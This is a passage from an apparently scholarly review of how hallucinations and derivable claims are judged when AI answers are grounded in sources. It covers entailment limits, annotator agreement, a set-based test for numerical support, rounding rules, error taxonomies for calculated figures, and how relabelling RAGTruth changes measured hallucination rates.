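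People do not reliably agree even on when a premise is missing. Pastor and Oostdijk asked annotators to read 1,482 tweets about immigration and COVID-19 and mark those that contained an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. At least three people annotated each tweet, and the agreement score was 0.516, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Political tweets are probably harder to interpret than annual reports, since their writers may omit a premise because it is contentious.

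The number of steps matters because a chain of obvious inferences can lead to a conclusion that is far from obvious. Korman and colleagues imagine a proof with 100 steps, each of which follows trivially from the one before. A reader who sees only the axioms is not justified in inferring the theorem, because the reader does not have the justification that the proof provides. A model that prints only the result of a long calculation leaves its reader in a similar position, but printing the intermediate steps as well lets the reader check each one.

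Certainty cannot be defined as a minimum probability. With one ticket in a million, John's chance of losing the raffle is 99.9999%, surely higher than the chance that a cardinal shot in May 1993 died before the end of that year. Yet PASCAL's annotators accepted the inference that the cardinal died, while Korman and colleagues reject the inference that John lost. The texts provide different kinds of evidence, since the shootout report describes an event that would normally have caused the death by then, whereas the raffle sentence applies equally to the winner and to everyone else. Rashkin and colleagues let the evaluator choose the required level of confidence, so two evaluators can apply the same definition and report different results.

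The last limit depends on the audience. Most New Zealanders know that Tauranga is in New Zealand, so they can infer Phil Rudd's country from "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga", while many people elsewhere would have to look it up. Korman and colleagues therefore revise their definition so that a text entails a hypothesis relative to a group G if a typical member of G would be justified in inferring the hypothesis from the text. In grounded generation, G could be the annotators who label the answers or the people who will use them. Benchmark builders usually have access only to the annotators, whose labels may not suit a hospital or a law firm.

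### Sentence H and a chemical formula

Sentence H and a specialist example from Korman and colleagues show that the limits can give different results. In the specialist example, the source states that ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green, and the claim is that FeSO₄·7H₂O is green. The name and the formula refer to the same compound.

| Limit | H: "It had no night ward at the end of 2025" | "FeSO₄·7H₂O is green" |
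|---|---|---|
| Outside premise | The ward did not reopen between March and the end of December | The name and the formula refer to the same compound |
| Steps | One | One |
| Certainty | High, but a reopening is possible | Complete, once the reader accepts the premise |
| Reader | Almost anyone | Someone who knows some chemistry |

H does not follow logically from the report, because wards do sometimes reopen. But it is an annual report that includes the patient count for 2025, so it was presumably written after the year ended and would probably have mentioned a reopening. This resembles the inference from "most passengers survived" to "some passengers died", since both depend on what a cooperative writer would have included. The same sentence in a newspaper from March 2025 would support H much less, because the journalist could not have known about a reopening in the autumn.

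H would probably pass PASCAL's test, as the cardinal's death did, and most readers of the report would be justified in inferring it. It would be less likely to meet the stricter instructions that Rashkin and colleagues gave their annotators, because the report does not state that the ward stayed closed. H is best described as supported by the report on the assumption that the ward did not reopen. Adding a fourth sentence to the report, "A new night ward opened in October", would remove that support and contradict H, even though the sentence about March would still be there. Korman and colleagues point out that new information can undo textual entailment in general, whereas adding premises to a valid logical deduction never makes it invalid.

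The chemical claim is more certain than H, but fewer people can see that it follows. A chemist would want a search tool to treat the name and the formula as equivalent. An annotator who doesn't know chemistry would have good reason to mark the claim as unsupported, though a chemist would consider that a mistake. An answer could supply the missing premise in a few extra words by giving both the name and the formula.

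### How far people agree

If whether a claim is derivable depends on the reader, it matters whether readers agree. Three datasets provide some evidence on this, although none was designed to measure agreement on calculated figures.

*Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) divides entailed claims into two groups. An explicit entailment follows from the words and grammar of a text, for example through a synonym or a pronoun. An implied entailment needs a further mental step, which may involve logic, knowledge of the world, conversational conventions or figurative language. In one example, a cashier asks Alex whether he has brought a bag, and Alex curses himself for forgetting and says he needs to buy one. An explicit entailment is that Alex needs to buy a bag, and an implied one is that the shop does not give bags away.

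The INLI dataset contains 10,000 short texts and 40,000 claims. For each text, a language model wrote one implied claim, one explicit claim, one that the text leaves open and one that contradicts it. To check the labels, the six authors annotated 200 text-claim pairs, with three people on each. Their agreement was 0.711 on Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). For 93.5% of the pairs, at least two of the three annotators chose the dataset's label.

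These figures suggest that people can recognise implied claims fairly consistently, but the conditions were favourable. The annotators had written the definitions themselves and practised on 16 examples, which they were encouraged to discuss. The dataset also consists mainly of social situations, such as refused invitations and food fights. Havaldar and colleagues caution that a claim may follow "for some readers, but not all", because people from different cultures interpret behaviour differently. Their categories also put B and H together. Both need a further mental step, but only B is certain given the report.

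The same study shows that automatic checkers can miss implied claims. Havaldar and colleagues trained four models, each on a different older entailment dataset, and tested them on INLI. The models correctly identified between 90.5% and 98.3% of the explicit entailments. On implied entailments, three of the four scored between 50.0% and 52.8%, and the fourth scored 71.4%. A separate classifier labelled only 4% to 16% of the entailed claims in the older datasets as implied, so the models had seen few implied claims in training. An evaluation that relies on such a checker could report many sound inferences as hallucinations.

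Agreement was much lower when the claims concerned people's reasons and feelings. In *FECT*, Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) studied Cresta's software for analysing conversations between customers and call-centre staff. A typical claim is "The customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage". The customer had mentioned wanting a specific dentist and then asked to change plans, but never said that the dentist was the reason for the change.

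Two annotators who judged such claims without guidance reached a kappa of 0.28. Shin and colleagues then wrote a procedure that breaks each claim into parts. Annotators first look for direct mentions of concrete things, such as the plan and the dentist, and then for explicit or implied evidence for descriptive words and words about feelings or choices. Finally, they check the relation between the parts, here the customer's reason. A claim passes only if every part does. With this procedure, kappa rose to 0.58.

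Agreement rose again to 0.82 after Shin and colleagues removed the claims that people could reasonably judge either way. The final benchmark has 410 claims, 345 of which count as factual. The second increase is weak evidence that people agree on inferences in general, since removing disputed cases is bound to raise agreement. The removed claims, which are more informative, included 31 about sentiment and 53 about relations between things. In one case, a customer was "concerned" about a card that had not arrived, and the claim described the customer as frustrated. In another, the annotators could not agree whether a customer had chosen a plan for its coverage or because of a house move. The sentence "The night ward closed because patient numbers rose" would be open to the same disagreement.

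Some evaluators put these cases in a separate category. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent et al., 2025) calls a summary ambiguous if it has several correct readings in the context of its document that lead to opposite verdicts on its faithfulness. The paper lists 16 types of ambiguity in three main groups: implicit reasoning, the meaning of words and sentences, and the way a summary handles context. In an example of implicit reasoning, a document reports that a boy's parents rescued him from a pit, and the summary says that they "jumped in and pulled him to safety". The document doesn't support "jumped in" if the phrase is taken literally, since the parents could have used a rope, but the phrase can also mean that they intervened.

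Professional linguists annotated 770 sentences from meeting summaries, and two experts reviewed each answer and made the final decision. They identified 131 (17%) as ambiguous, with agreement on ambiguity of about 0.73. Implicit reasoning accounted for 29% of the ambiguous sentences, so about 38 of the 770, or one in twenty, had an unclear status because of an inference. The proportion would presumably be higher in answers that analyse their sources instead of condensing them.

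Koupaee and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the ambiguous sentences. In one method, they asked one model 41 times whether a summary was faithful and treated a nearly even split as a sign of ambiguity. This was 52.0% accurate, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy rose to 71.4% when they assigned opposing views to several copies of a model, had them debate, and asked whether both sides had produced sound arguments. The comparison suggests that a model acting as judge can give consistent answers about a claim on which reasonable readers differ. The models were versions of Llama 3 from 2024, so current ones might do better.

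In these studies, people disagree mostly about motives, feelings and loosely worded descriptions. Arithmetic leaves much less room for disagreement once people agree which numbers to use. People are therefore more likely to agree on B than on a claim about why a customer chose a plan, although none of the three studies reports a separate result for calculations.

### Recording the kind of support

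Sarkar and colleagues suggest that evaluators replace the single "supported" category with a fixed list of relations and record which one holds between each statement and its source document. Their provisional examples are direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction and support that depends on additional assumptions. An interface could then show readers which statements the model had copied and which it had inferred, so that they could focus on checking the inferred ones.

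Answers to even a simple question can have several of these relations to the source. Sarkar and colleagues asked four commercial systems for a fictional company's revenue in the second quarter of 2025, using a report that gave "total revenue". One system repeated the figure, a second quoted some of the surrounding words and a third rounded it. The fourth paraphrased the report in a full sentence about "revenue" in that quarter, which assumes that the user meant total revenue. A question such as "Is Acme doing well?" requires larger assumptions, because the system has to decide what counts as doing well before it can use any of the figures.

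Sarkar and colleagues propose to build the list from existing theories of argument. One candidate is the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model, which separates a claim from the grounds for it and from the warrant that connects them. In H, the claim is that there was no night ward at the end of the year, the ground is the closure in March, and the warrant is that a closed ward stays closed unless the report mentions a reopening. Annotators would have to be able to tell the relations in the list apart, and the differences would have to be useful to readers. Sarkar and colleagues have not yet tested the proposal on either group.

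Their main worry is that relations that depend on assumptions could "proliferate rapidly", because almost any inference can seem to need a tacit premise. The revenue example shows how easily this happens, and Pastor and Oostdijk's point about trivial premises shows why there is no natural point at which to stop adding them. Even B assumes that the report counted patients in the same way in both years. If annotators had to record every such assumption, each would probably record different ones, and nearly every statement would carry the same warning.

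A short list of categories would reduce this problem. It might separate claims that restate the source, claims that follow from it by logic or arithmetic, and claims that need an outside premise an informed reader could reasonably question. The agreement on INLI's four labels gives some reason to think annotators could use a list this size. B would go in the second group, because a reader can normally assume that counting is consistent within one report. The chemical claim would need its premise stated for a general reader but not for a chemist. H would go in the third group, and its label could read "supported if the ward did not reopen".

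## Calculated figures, false precision and contradiction

An evaluator can test support more exactly for figures than for most claims, because a statement about a quantity limits its possible values. "More than 1,200 patients" allows 1,201 or 5,000 but not 900. The evaluator can therefore check a figure against its source by comparing the values each allows.

### A test for numbers

Let S be the set of values that the source allows for a quantity, and O the set that the output allows.

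- If S lies wholly inside O, the claim is supported. It is true for every value that the source leaves possible.
- If S and O have no value in common, the claim is contradicted.
- Otherwise the claim is unsupported. Some of the values that the source allows would make it true, and others would make it false.

The test restates van Deemter's logical scheme for quantities. One of his examples shows how S and O work, though he does not use those symbols. In that example, the source states that the temperature is above 22°C, so S contains every temperature above 22°C.

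| Output | Comparison of S and O | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| "above 21" | O contains all of S | Supported |
| "above 23" | O leaves out part of S, such as 22.5 | Unsupported |
| "below 25" | O and S share only the values between 22 and 25 | Unsupported |
| "below 22" | O and S share nothing | Contradicted |

Of the two unsupported outputs, "above 23" keeps only some of the source's values, since every temperature above 23 is also above 22, while "below 25" also admits temperatures that the source excludes. False precision, as in "above 23", means that O lies wholly inside S and is smaller than it. An invented figure is the extreme case. The clinic's report doesn't mention spending, so S contains every possible amount, and any particular sum is a tiny part of it.

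Ravichander, Naik and colleagues (2019), in *EQUATE*, wrote a program that makes a similar comparison. It represents each quantity in a text as a single value or a range, combines the source's quantities by arithmetic, and checks whether the result equals the quantity in the claim or falls within it.

One of their examples comes from a primary election. The source gives David Dewhurst 48% of the vote with 99.6% of precincts counted, and the claim is that he fails to get 50%. If all precincts have the same number of voters, S runs from 47.8%, his final share if he wins none of the remaining votes, to 48.2%, his share if he wins all of them. This range is below 50%, so the claim is supported. The assumption of equal precincts is unstated but safe, because only an enormous uncounted precinct could change the result.

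The evaluator has to decide which premises to allow before applying the test, because the premises determine S. The test also needs a consistent source. If the source contradicts itself about a quantity, S is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set and overlaps with none, so the test would count every claim about that quantity as both supported and contradicted. An evaluator would do better to report the conflict in the source.

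### The clinic's figures

The clinic saw 1,240 patients in 2024 and 1,550 in 2025, and about a third of the 2025 patients were under 18. Sentences B to E each make a claim about these numbers.

B ("Patient numbers rose 25%") is supported. The source allows only one value for the increase, exactly 25%, because 1,550 divided by 1,240 is 1.25. In ordinary writing, "25%" covers any value that rounds to it, from 24.5% to 25.5%, which includes the source's value.

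The report contradicts C ("Patient numbers rose 20%"). It doesn't state a growth rate, but its two totals entail a rise of 25%, because growth is measured against the earlier year (310 / 1,240). The 20% comes from dividing the increase by the later year's total instead (310 / 1,550). That figure would be correct in a different sentence, such as "The clinic saw 20% fewer patients in 2024 than in 2025".

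Ravichander and colleagues also treat wrong results as contradictions. In one of their arithmetic problems, a farmer has 6,048 lambs, each black or white, and 193 are white, so 5,855 are black. They made contradicted claims from problems like this by replacing the correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong number close to it.

D ("517 of the 2025 patients were under 18") is unsupported because of false precision. The model presumably got 517 by rounding up a third of 1,550 (516.67), but the report gives only "about a third". If that means 30% to 36%, 517 is one of 94 possible values, from 465 to 558. The report would support "More than 400 patients were under 18" and contradict "400 patients were under 18".

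The limits of 30% and 36% are a choice. With limits of 32% and 35%, the range would shrink to 496–542. D would remain unsupported, but a claim of 480 would change from unsupported to contradicted. A vague expression in the source therefore makes the border between these two labels vague too.

E ("Patient numbers fell in 2025") is contradicted. The source allows only one change, a rise of 310, and "fell" allows only decreases.

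### Rounding

The invented company report that Sarkar and colleagues used gives total revenue as $847.2 million. This supports an answer of "over $847 million". It also supports "about $850 million" on any normal reading of "about", because $850 million is only a third of one per cent higher than the reported figure.

"$850 million" without "about" is harder to classify. The source contradicts it if the figure is rounded to the nearest million, but supports it if the figure is rounded to the nearest ten million, which covers everything from $845 million to $855 million. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarises linguistic research that favours the second reading. People usually understand round numbers as approximate and other numbers as precise, so calling 52 "50" is normally acceptable, while calling 50 "52" can mislead. "$850 million" is therefore a fair report of $847.2 million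 in a news summary, though perhaps not in an audit.

Evaluators have written several rules for rounding. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) proposes that models attach a tag to each number, linking it to a value in structured data. A program then checks for an exact match, a match after rounding, or, when the number comes with a word like "about", a match within a set tolerance. A number without a tag always counts as unverified. Sentence B would therefore be unverified without a tag, even though its figure is right.

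*FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from company reports, rounds the model's figure and the correct figure to the coarser precision of the two. It would accept $850 million when the correct figure is $847.2 million. The rule is symmetric, so it would also accept $847.2 million when the correct figure is $850 million, which means it cannot detect false precision. This probably matters little in *FAITH*, where the tables often contain a finer figure than the text. Taken literally, the rule would also match "$1 billion" to $847.2 million.

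*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), a system for checking financial answers, allows a difference of 0.5% when it recalculates a figure but looks for an exact match when the model has copied one from a table. With the 0.5% tolerance, "Patient numbers rose 25.1%" would pass.

Checkers can also be too strict. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B as a judge. The judge often marked a claim false if it involved any rounding, so the researchers changed the prompt to allow minor differences. Guo and colleagues found that hedging words such as "approximately" and "roughly" accounted for 52% of their checker's false alarms. A model being checked could get a worse score for writing "about $850 million", although the wording is accurate.

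Rounding in the source also limits the precision of anything calculated from it. In a case that Zhang and colleagues describe, a fund bought 90% of a venture, which in turn bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. The models had to work out what the fund paid for its share. A table in the company's report gave an 18.1% ownership share of the centre and the matching share of its mortgage debt, $7.2 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned as follows:

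1. Total debt: $7.2 million / 0.181 = $39.7 million
2. Value of the centre after debt: $62.1 million − $39.7 million = $22.4 million
3. The fund's 90%: $20.2 million

The company had reported $20.2 million, so the answer counted as correct. But the inputs are rounded. The $7.2 million could be from $7.15 million to $7.25 million, and the other inputs have similar margins. If the 90% is exact, the result could be between about $19.7 million and $20.5 million. Without rounding between steps, the same calculation gives $20.1 million. These inputs support "about $20 million", and the exact match with the company's figure was partly luck.

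### Where the precision and logic categories fail

Under the working definitions, a precision error is compatible with the source, while a logic error contradicts it. The test for numbers shows several problems with pairing them.

First, the label "precision error" covers both supported and unsupported claims. D is unsupported, while B is supported but has no citation or visible calculation. Readers therefore cannot tell from the label whether a figure is reliable, which is usually what they most need to know.

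A precision error can also be larger than a logic error, although the names suggest otherwise. "Patient numbers rose 25.1%" is wrong by a tenth of a percentage point, but it contradicts the source, so it is a logic error. D could be wrong by 52 patients, or 11% of the true number, and still be a precision error. The size of a mistake matters to users, but it does not determine how the claim relates to the source.

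A scale error can make a figure contradict its source even when the digits are right. Zhang and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote "$150" where the answer was "$150 million", making the figure a million times too small. Correcting scale errors alone would have raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on their benchmark from 37.0% to 57.7%.

Some claims fit neither category. Sentence F ("The rise followed an advertising campaign") contradicts nothing in the report, so it is not a logic error. It contains no figure, and the model cannot have left out a derivation because none exists. Calling it a precision error because it has no citation would put an invented event in the same category as sentence A, which copies the patient count exactly.

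Finally, "logic error" seems to describe a cause, but its definition concerns only the result. *FinanceReasoning* (2025) divides wrong answers to financial problems into four groups by cause: misunderstanding the problem, using the wrong formula, taking the wrong number from the data, and miscalculating, including rounding errors that build up over several steps. In the shopping centre case, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million. They multiplied correctly but ignored the mortgage.

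The answer alone often doesn't show what caused the error. C could come from a mistaken belief about how growth rates work, or from confusing the two years. An evaluator who sees only "20%" can tell that it contradicts the source, but needs the model's working to tell why. The contradiction and its cause are therefore worth recording separately.

### How error schemes classify numbers

Published schemes treat wrong figures very differently. The simplest, in Thomson and Reiter's (2020) *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, puts copied and calculated figures in one category, "incorrect number". Three people annotated 21 computer-written basketball stories and found 418 errors, of which 184 (44%) were in this category. The count depends partly on a rule that when an error can be marked in several ways, annotators choose the one that gives the fewest errors.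 If a story credits Lou Williams with Solomon Hill's 30 points and 6 rebounds, they mark one wrong name instead of two wrong numbers.

Thomson and Reiter also check whether a statement is true in the world, not whether it follows from the data, which they believe is closer to what users want. Under this standard, an invented figure that happens to be right is not an error. A competition based on their method, reported in *Generation Challenges* (2021), used the same standard. Van Deemter assumes their scheme would label all four of his temperature outputs as number errors, but this seems wrong for "above 21", which must be true if the temperature is above 22.

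Under this scheme, annotators can also mark a derivable figure as "not checkable". One story stated that a player was averaging 19 points "on the season so far". The reference sites listed points per game and per season, but not the average at a given date. An annotator could calculate it from the earlier games, but Thomson and Reiter did not want annotators to spend so long on one claim. They put such figures in the same category as uncheckable claims about what players were worried about.

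Other schemes classify wrong numbers by whether the model had to reason to produce them. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, count a wrong day in Lionel Messi's date of birth as an "entity" error. But they exclude errors in numerical and logical reasoning from their study, so C would not appear in their hallucination rates. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, by contrast, treat reasoning errors as one of four kinds of hallucination. Of the benchmark's 9,448 test items, 2,995 test for these errors, including 559 in mathematics.

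Researchers who count a miscalculation as a hallucination disagree about whether it is intrinsic or extrinsic. In *FG-PRM*, a paper on mathematical reasoning, Li, Luo and Du (2024) make "calculation error" a separate category and classify it as extrinsic, because external information or tools can verify it. Zhang and colleagues classify miscalculations from a company's tables as intrinsic, because the errors misrepresent the source. Intrinsic fits the usual definitions better, since a calculator can speed up the check on C but adds no facts about the clinic.

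*FinChain* (2025) uses "hallucination" only for quantities and steps that the input does not support, and counts wrong arithmetic separately. In its example, a model needs a company's market value and writes "Assume 500M shares", although the problem does not give the number of shares. By the test for numbers, the assumed figure is unsupported and a miscalculation is contradicted, so *FinChain*'s division matches this distinction more closely than the others do.

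A count can be faithful even if the number appears nowhere in the source. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that corrects summaries of BBC articles. It looks for names and quantities in the summary that do not appear in similar form in the article, and may replace them with ones that do. One summary reported that "three" fugitives had been arrested. The article did not state the number, but a reader could infer it from the events described. The program changed "three" to "two", which contradicted the article.

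Other such cases appeared in a sample of 95 changed summaries. The share that annotators judged faithful rose from 23.8% to 59.5%, but the share with intrinsic hallucinations also rose, from 1.7% to 29.1%. In one example, the program changed Helmut Kohl's age at death from 87 to 39 because 39 was in the article and 87 was not. Checking whether a number appears in the source catches many invented figures, but it doesn't reliably show whether the source supports the claim.

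### How often models get calculated figures wrong

Zhang and colleagues compared how well models copy and calculate figures. They took sentences from the 2024 annual reports of 453 large US companies, removed a figure from each, and asked models to restore it from the tables and surrounding text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three leading 2025 models and the number of test items for each type of figure.

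| Model | Copied from one cell (1,606) | Same measure compared across periods or categories (635) | Two measures combined (135) | Longer calculation (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 94.0 | 96.3 | 90.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.0 | 82.6 | 94.1 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 77.8 | 30.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as calculations become more complex, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on simple calculations than on copying. The low scores for longer calculations come from ten items. The benchmark also kept only figures that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had all classed as answerable, which may have removed the hardest cases.

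Guo and colleagues found a clearer difference in answers from two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Financial experts checked 4,847 claims against company filings. They judged 28.4% of calculated figures, such as profit margins, to be contradicted or unverifiable, compared with 19.7% of figures that the models could have read directly. The 28.4% rate includes invented figures as well as wrong calculations, so it overstates how often the arithmetic was wrong.

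Newer models still made many mistakes on a narrower task. *CIFQA* (Parekh, Tiwari and Saxena, 2026) tested models on 101 questions about interest on fixed-term bank deposits in India, giving each model the formulas and interest rates. The error rate was 54.95% for GPT-5.3, 29.70% for Gemini 3 and 16.34% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It fell to 4.46% when a language model only interpreted the question and ordinary code did the calculation.

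Parekh and colleagues call these failures "arithmetic hallucinations", but the term covers more than arithmetic. An answer fails if it is off by more than one rupee, and the causes include choosing the wrong interest rate and mishandling leap years. The published hallucination rate is 100% minus accuracy, and accuracy also requires suitable formatting, so a correct figure in the wrong format could count as a hallucination. The results are good evidence that models make mistakes with complicated deposit rules, but much weaker evidence about a percentage change like B, which takes one division.

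Calculating correctly is also a different ability from recognising when to give no figure. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested this by training Mistral 7B, a small open model, on financial text and then asking it to summarise reports. The original model invented sums of money in 5.4% of its summaries, compared with 82.5% after training on financial writing. The rate was 90.8% for a version also trained on financial questions and calculations, although the paper's abstract gives 98%.

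The problem was worst when the report contained no absolute amounts. The original model invented an amount in 0.8% of these cases, compared with 90% to 100% for the trained versions. Some trained versions inserted the same figure, such as "USD 3.3 billion", into summaries of unrelated reports. None of the calculation exercises had taught the model when to leave a number out. The experiment used one small model, so the rates may not apply to larger ones, but it shows that practice with arithmetic does not necessarily reduce unsupported figures.

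### How often checkers get them wrong

Automatic checkers have trouble with calculated figures too. According to Guo and colleagues, general-purpose detectors miss 43% of calculation errors because they compare a claim's wording with the source instead of redoing the calculation. Their own checker identifies the likely formula from a list of 47, finds the inputs in the tables and recalculates the result. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, was 90.2 on calculated claims, compared with 71.3 for SelfCheckGPT, a general-purpose detector.

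The checker still had difficulty with small errors, catching 90.2% of all hallucinated claims but only 71.4% of those whose figure was within 5% of the correct one. People may not catch the errors it misses. In a four-week trial with 24 financial analysts, Guo and colleagues concluded that wrong derived figures were the hardest errors for humans to catch.

Stronger models acting as judges show a similar weakness. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), judges compared pairs of answers to medical questions. GPT-5 was right on 80% of the questions that required a clinical calculation and Claude Opus 4.6 on 79%, compared with 93% and 94% of the multiple-choice questions in MedBullets. An evaluation that relies on such a judge would make about three times as many mistakes on the calculations as on the multiple-choice questions.

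The form of a number can also affect whether a model recognises a false claim. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B, a small model, could still recognise false claims after researchers altered the figures in ways that kept the claims false. Its accuracy was 91.7% on the original claims, 86.9% when the figure became a range, and 95.7% when the figure was rounded. These results cover only false claims, so they do not show how often the model would reject a true approximation.

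Tests of approximate figures can also be too easy. *NumPert* (2025) turns true claims into false ones by multiplying the original number by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5, rounding the result and adding "about". Before rounding, every false figure is at least 40% away from the true one. A checker could pass this test and still be unable to tell whether "about 480 patients" is compatible with "about a third" of 1,550.

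## How labelling rules change measured hallucination rates

A measured hallucination rate depends on the rules people follow when they mark hallucinations. The effect is easiest to see in datasets whose creators counted disputed cases separately, and in answers labelled twice, by different people. Most of the answers below come from models from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are useful for comparing rules but a poor guide to current models.

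### Inferred details and blank fields in RAGTruth

Niu and colleagues divide the hallucinations in RAGTruth into conflicts with the source and "baseless" information, which the source does not back up. They then divide each group into evident and subtle cases, with examples such as these:

- Evident conflict: a restaurant's record shows that it takes no reservations, and the model writes that it does.
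- Subtle conflict: a reviewer had trouble getting a table because the restaurant is always crowded, and the model writes that it is "located in a crowded area".
- Evident baseless information: the record lists takeaway, and the model adds delivery.
- Subtle baseless information: a recipe mixes onions, cheese and bacon into mashed potatoes, and the model writes "cooked onions".

Annotators marked 14,289 passages in 7,664 answers, which is 43.1% of all the answers.

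The subtle baseless type matters most for derivable claims. It is unclear whether its definition includes sentence B from the clinic example ("Patient numbers rose 25%"). B could count as one of the "inferred details, insights, or sentiments" the definition covers, but the definition also describes the added information as lacking verifiability, and anyone with the clinic's report can verify B. The two published examples don't show how the annotators would have treated a correct calculation, because neither claim follows from its source. "Cooked onions" is a reasonable guess, but a cook could use raw ones. In the other example, a review praises a restaurant's happy hour and the model invents the detail that it runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm.

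The instructions Niu and colleagues wrote for automatic checkers are more lenient. They define baseless information as information "not substantiated by or inferred from" the source. A checker that followed this wording could accept a sound inference that an annotator had marked as subtle baseless information, and the benchmark would count the checker as wrong.

Some marked passages carry an extra flag. One flag marks content the source doesn't mention but that may be true, such as the restaurant's credit cards, and applies to 1,928 passages (13.5%). The other marks claims based on blank fields in restaurant records, which models often treat as "no", and applies to 1,642 passages (11.5%).

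Niu and colleagues count negative claims based on blank fields as hallucinations because the records normally use "False" or "No" for a negative. This is a fair reading of the data. If the field for outdoor seating is blank, the claim "The restaurant has no outdoor seating" is unsupported. However, the models' prompt lacked the explanation, included in the checkers' prompt, that a blank means "unknown". It contained instructions to use only the data provided and not to make anything up.

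The table shows how many marked passages remain for each model after the flagged ones are removed. The last column is correct only if no passage has both flags.

| Model | All marked passages | Without blank fields read as "no" | Also without possibly true additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 485 | 276 | 227 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 533 | 464 | 365 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2,608 | 2,336 | 1,867 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3,302 | 3,072 | 2,582 |
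| Mistral 7B | 3,562 | 3,139 | 2,821 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3,799 | 3,360 | 2,857 |

The models stay in the same order, but the gaps between them change. GPT-4 has 9% fewer marked passages than GPT-3.5 Turbo under the original rule and about 40% fewer when the blank fields are left out. The two flags account for more than half of GPT-4's marked passages but only about a fifth of Mistral 7B's. The strict rule therefore had the largest proportional effect on GPT-4, the model that made the fewest other errors.

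The ranking of models also depends on whether marked passages or answers are counted. GPT-4 had fewer marked passages than GPT-3.5 Turbo but slightly more answers with at least one (406 against 401), so counting answers would rank GPT-3.5 Turbo first.

Neither flag identifies correct inferences, so readers cannot recalculate RAGTruth's rates to exclude derivable claims, or tell from the published counts how many there were.

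### Labelling the same answers twice

Later researchers found many more hallucinations in the same answers. In 2025, Blue Guardrails published RAGTruth++, a new set of labels for 408 of those answers. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865 after two people independently reviewed each answer.

Yu and colleagues relabelled a larger set of 2,675 answers. They first used a language model to flag 1,546 answers where its judgement differed from the original label. Two of the researchers then reviewed each flagged answer independently and discussed their disagreements. The team kept the other labels after checking 70 of them and finding over 98% correct.

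The reviewers found hallucinations in 1.68 times as many answers as the original annotators had, and they found 3.1 times as many hallucinated passages. The original annotators had marked nothing in 676 of the answers that the reviewers flagged. If the reviewers cleared none of the answers that the original annotators had marked, the hallucination rate rose from about 37% to 62% without any change to the answers.

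The original annotators agreed at a high rate, but their labels could still be incomplete, since two people can overlook the same small error or share a lenient idea of what counts as one. The new labels also have weaknesses. The reviewers mostly saw answers whose labels a model had already disputed, which may have influenced them. They had also developed a detector that they later tested on these labels.

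Yu and colleagues sorted the 3,540 newly marked passages by type and published one example of each main type:

| Type | New passages | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 1,367 | 38.62% | The source describes Turkey as the easiest place from which to enter Syria. The model calls it a "common route". |
| Numerical or logical inconsistency | 900 | 25.42% | An illness affected 100 people, of whom 95 were passengers and 5 were crew. The model writes "100 passengers and 5 crew". |
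| Inference stated as fact | 621 | 17.54% | The source discusses whether a student fraternity could sue *Rolling Stone* magazine. The model presents the legal questions as settled. |
| Interference from prior knowledge | 286 | 8.08% | The source names a plaintiff as "Joe Doe". The model writes "John Doe". |
| Other | 366 | 10.34% | |

Whether any of these passages were sound inferences matters for derivable claims. The passenger count of 100 was not, because it contradicts the source's figure of 95. It is a logic error under the working definitions.

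In the fraternity example, the model wrote that the fraternity's ability to sue was limited because it was not a public figure, which according to Yu and colleagues reverses the source's reasoning. It also wrote that the fraternity "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm", but the source said only that damages would have to be established. The source contradicts the first claim and does not support the second, so neither is derivable.

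"Common route" comes closest to a sound inference, since people tend to use the easiest way into a country. But "common" describes how many people use a route, and the easiest route to a rarely visited place may carry little traffic. The claim needs an unstated premise about the number of travellers, and I expect careful readers to disagree about it.

None of the published examples, then, is a correct inference that the reviewers marked by mistake. But the other 620 passages in the "inference stated as fact" group could include well-founded conclusions that a model stated without hedging. The reviewers might have put Sentence H ("It had no night ward at the end of 2025") in that group.

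Yu and colleagues' labelling rule allows inference, since it counts a claim as supported if the source entails it. They illustrate this with an invented policy on free trials. One sentence limits extensions to the free-trial plan, another limits them to new users who have verified their identity, and a third allows eligible users one extension of seven days. The claim that verified new users can extend the free trial once by seven days counts as entailed, although no single sentence states it. B would presumably count as supported too.

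New labels also change detectors' scores. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, trained and tested LettuceDetect, a small model that marks hallucinated words, on RAGTruth's original labels. It found 62.1% of the hallucinated text in answers to questions and 35.5% in summaries. When Yu and colleagues tested LettuceDetect on RAGTruth++, which covers the same two tasks, it found 13.5%. But 91.2% of the text it marked was hallucinated, compared with 66.9% and 60.2% in Yamada and Arase's test. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different answers and separately trained copies of the detector. Still, more complete labels would produce this pattern, because more of the text a detector marked would count as hallucinated, and so would more of the text it missed.

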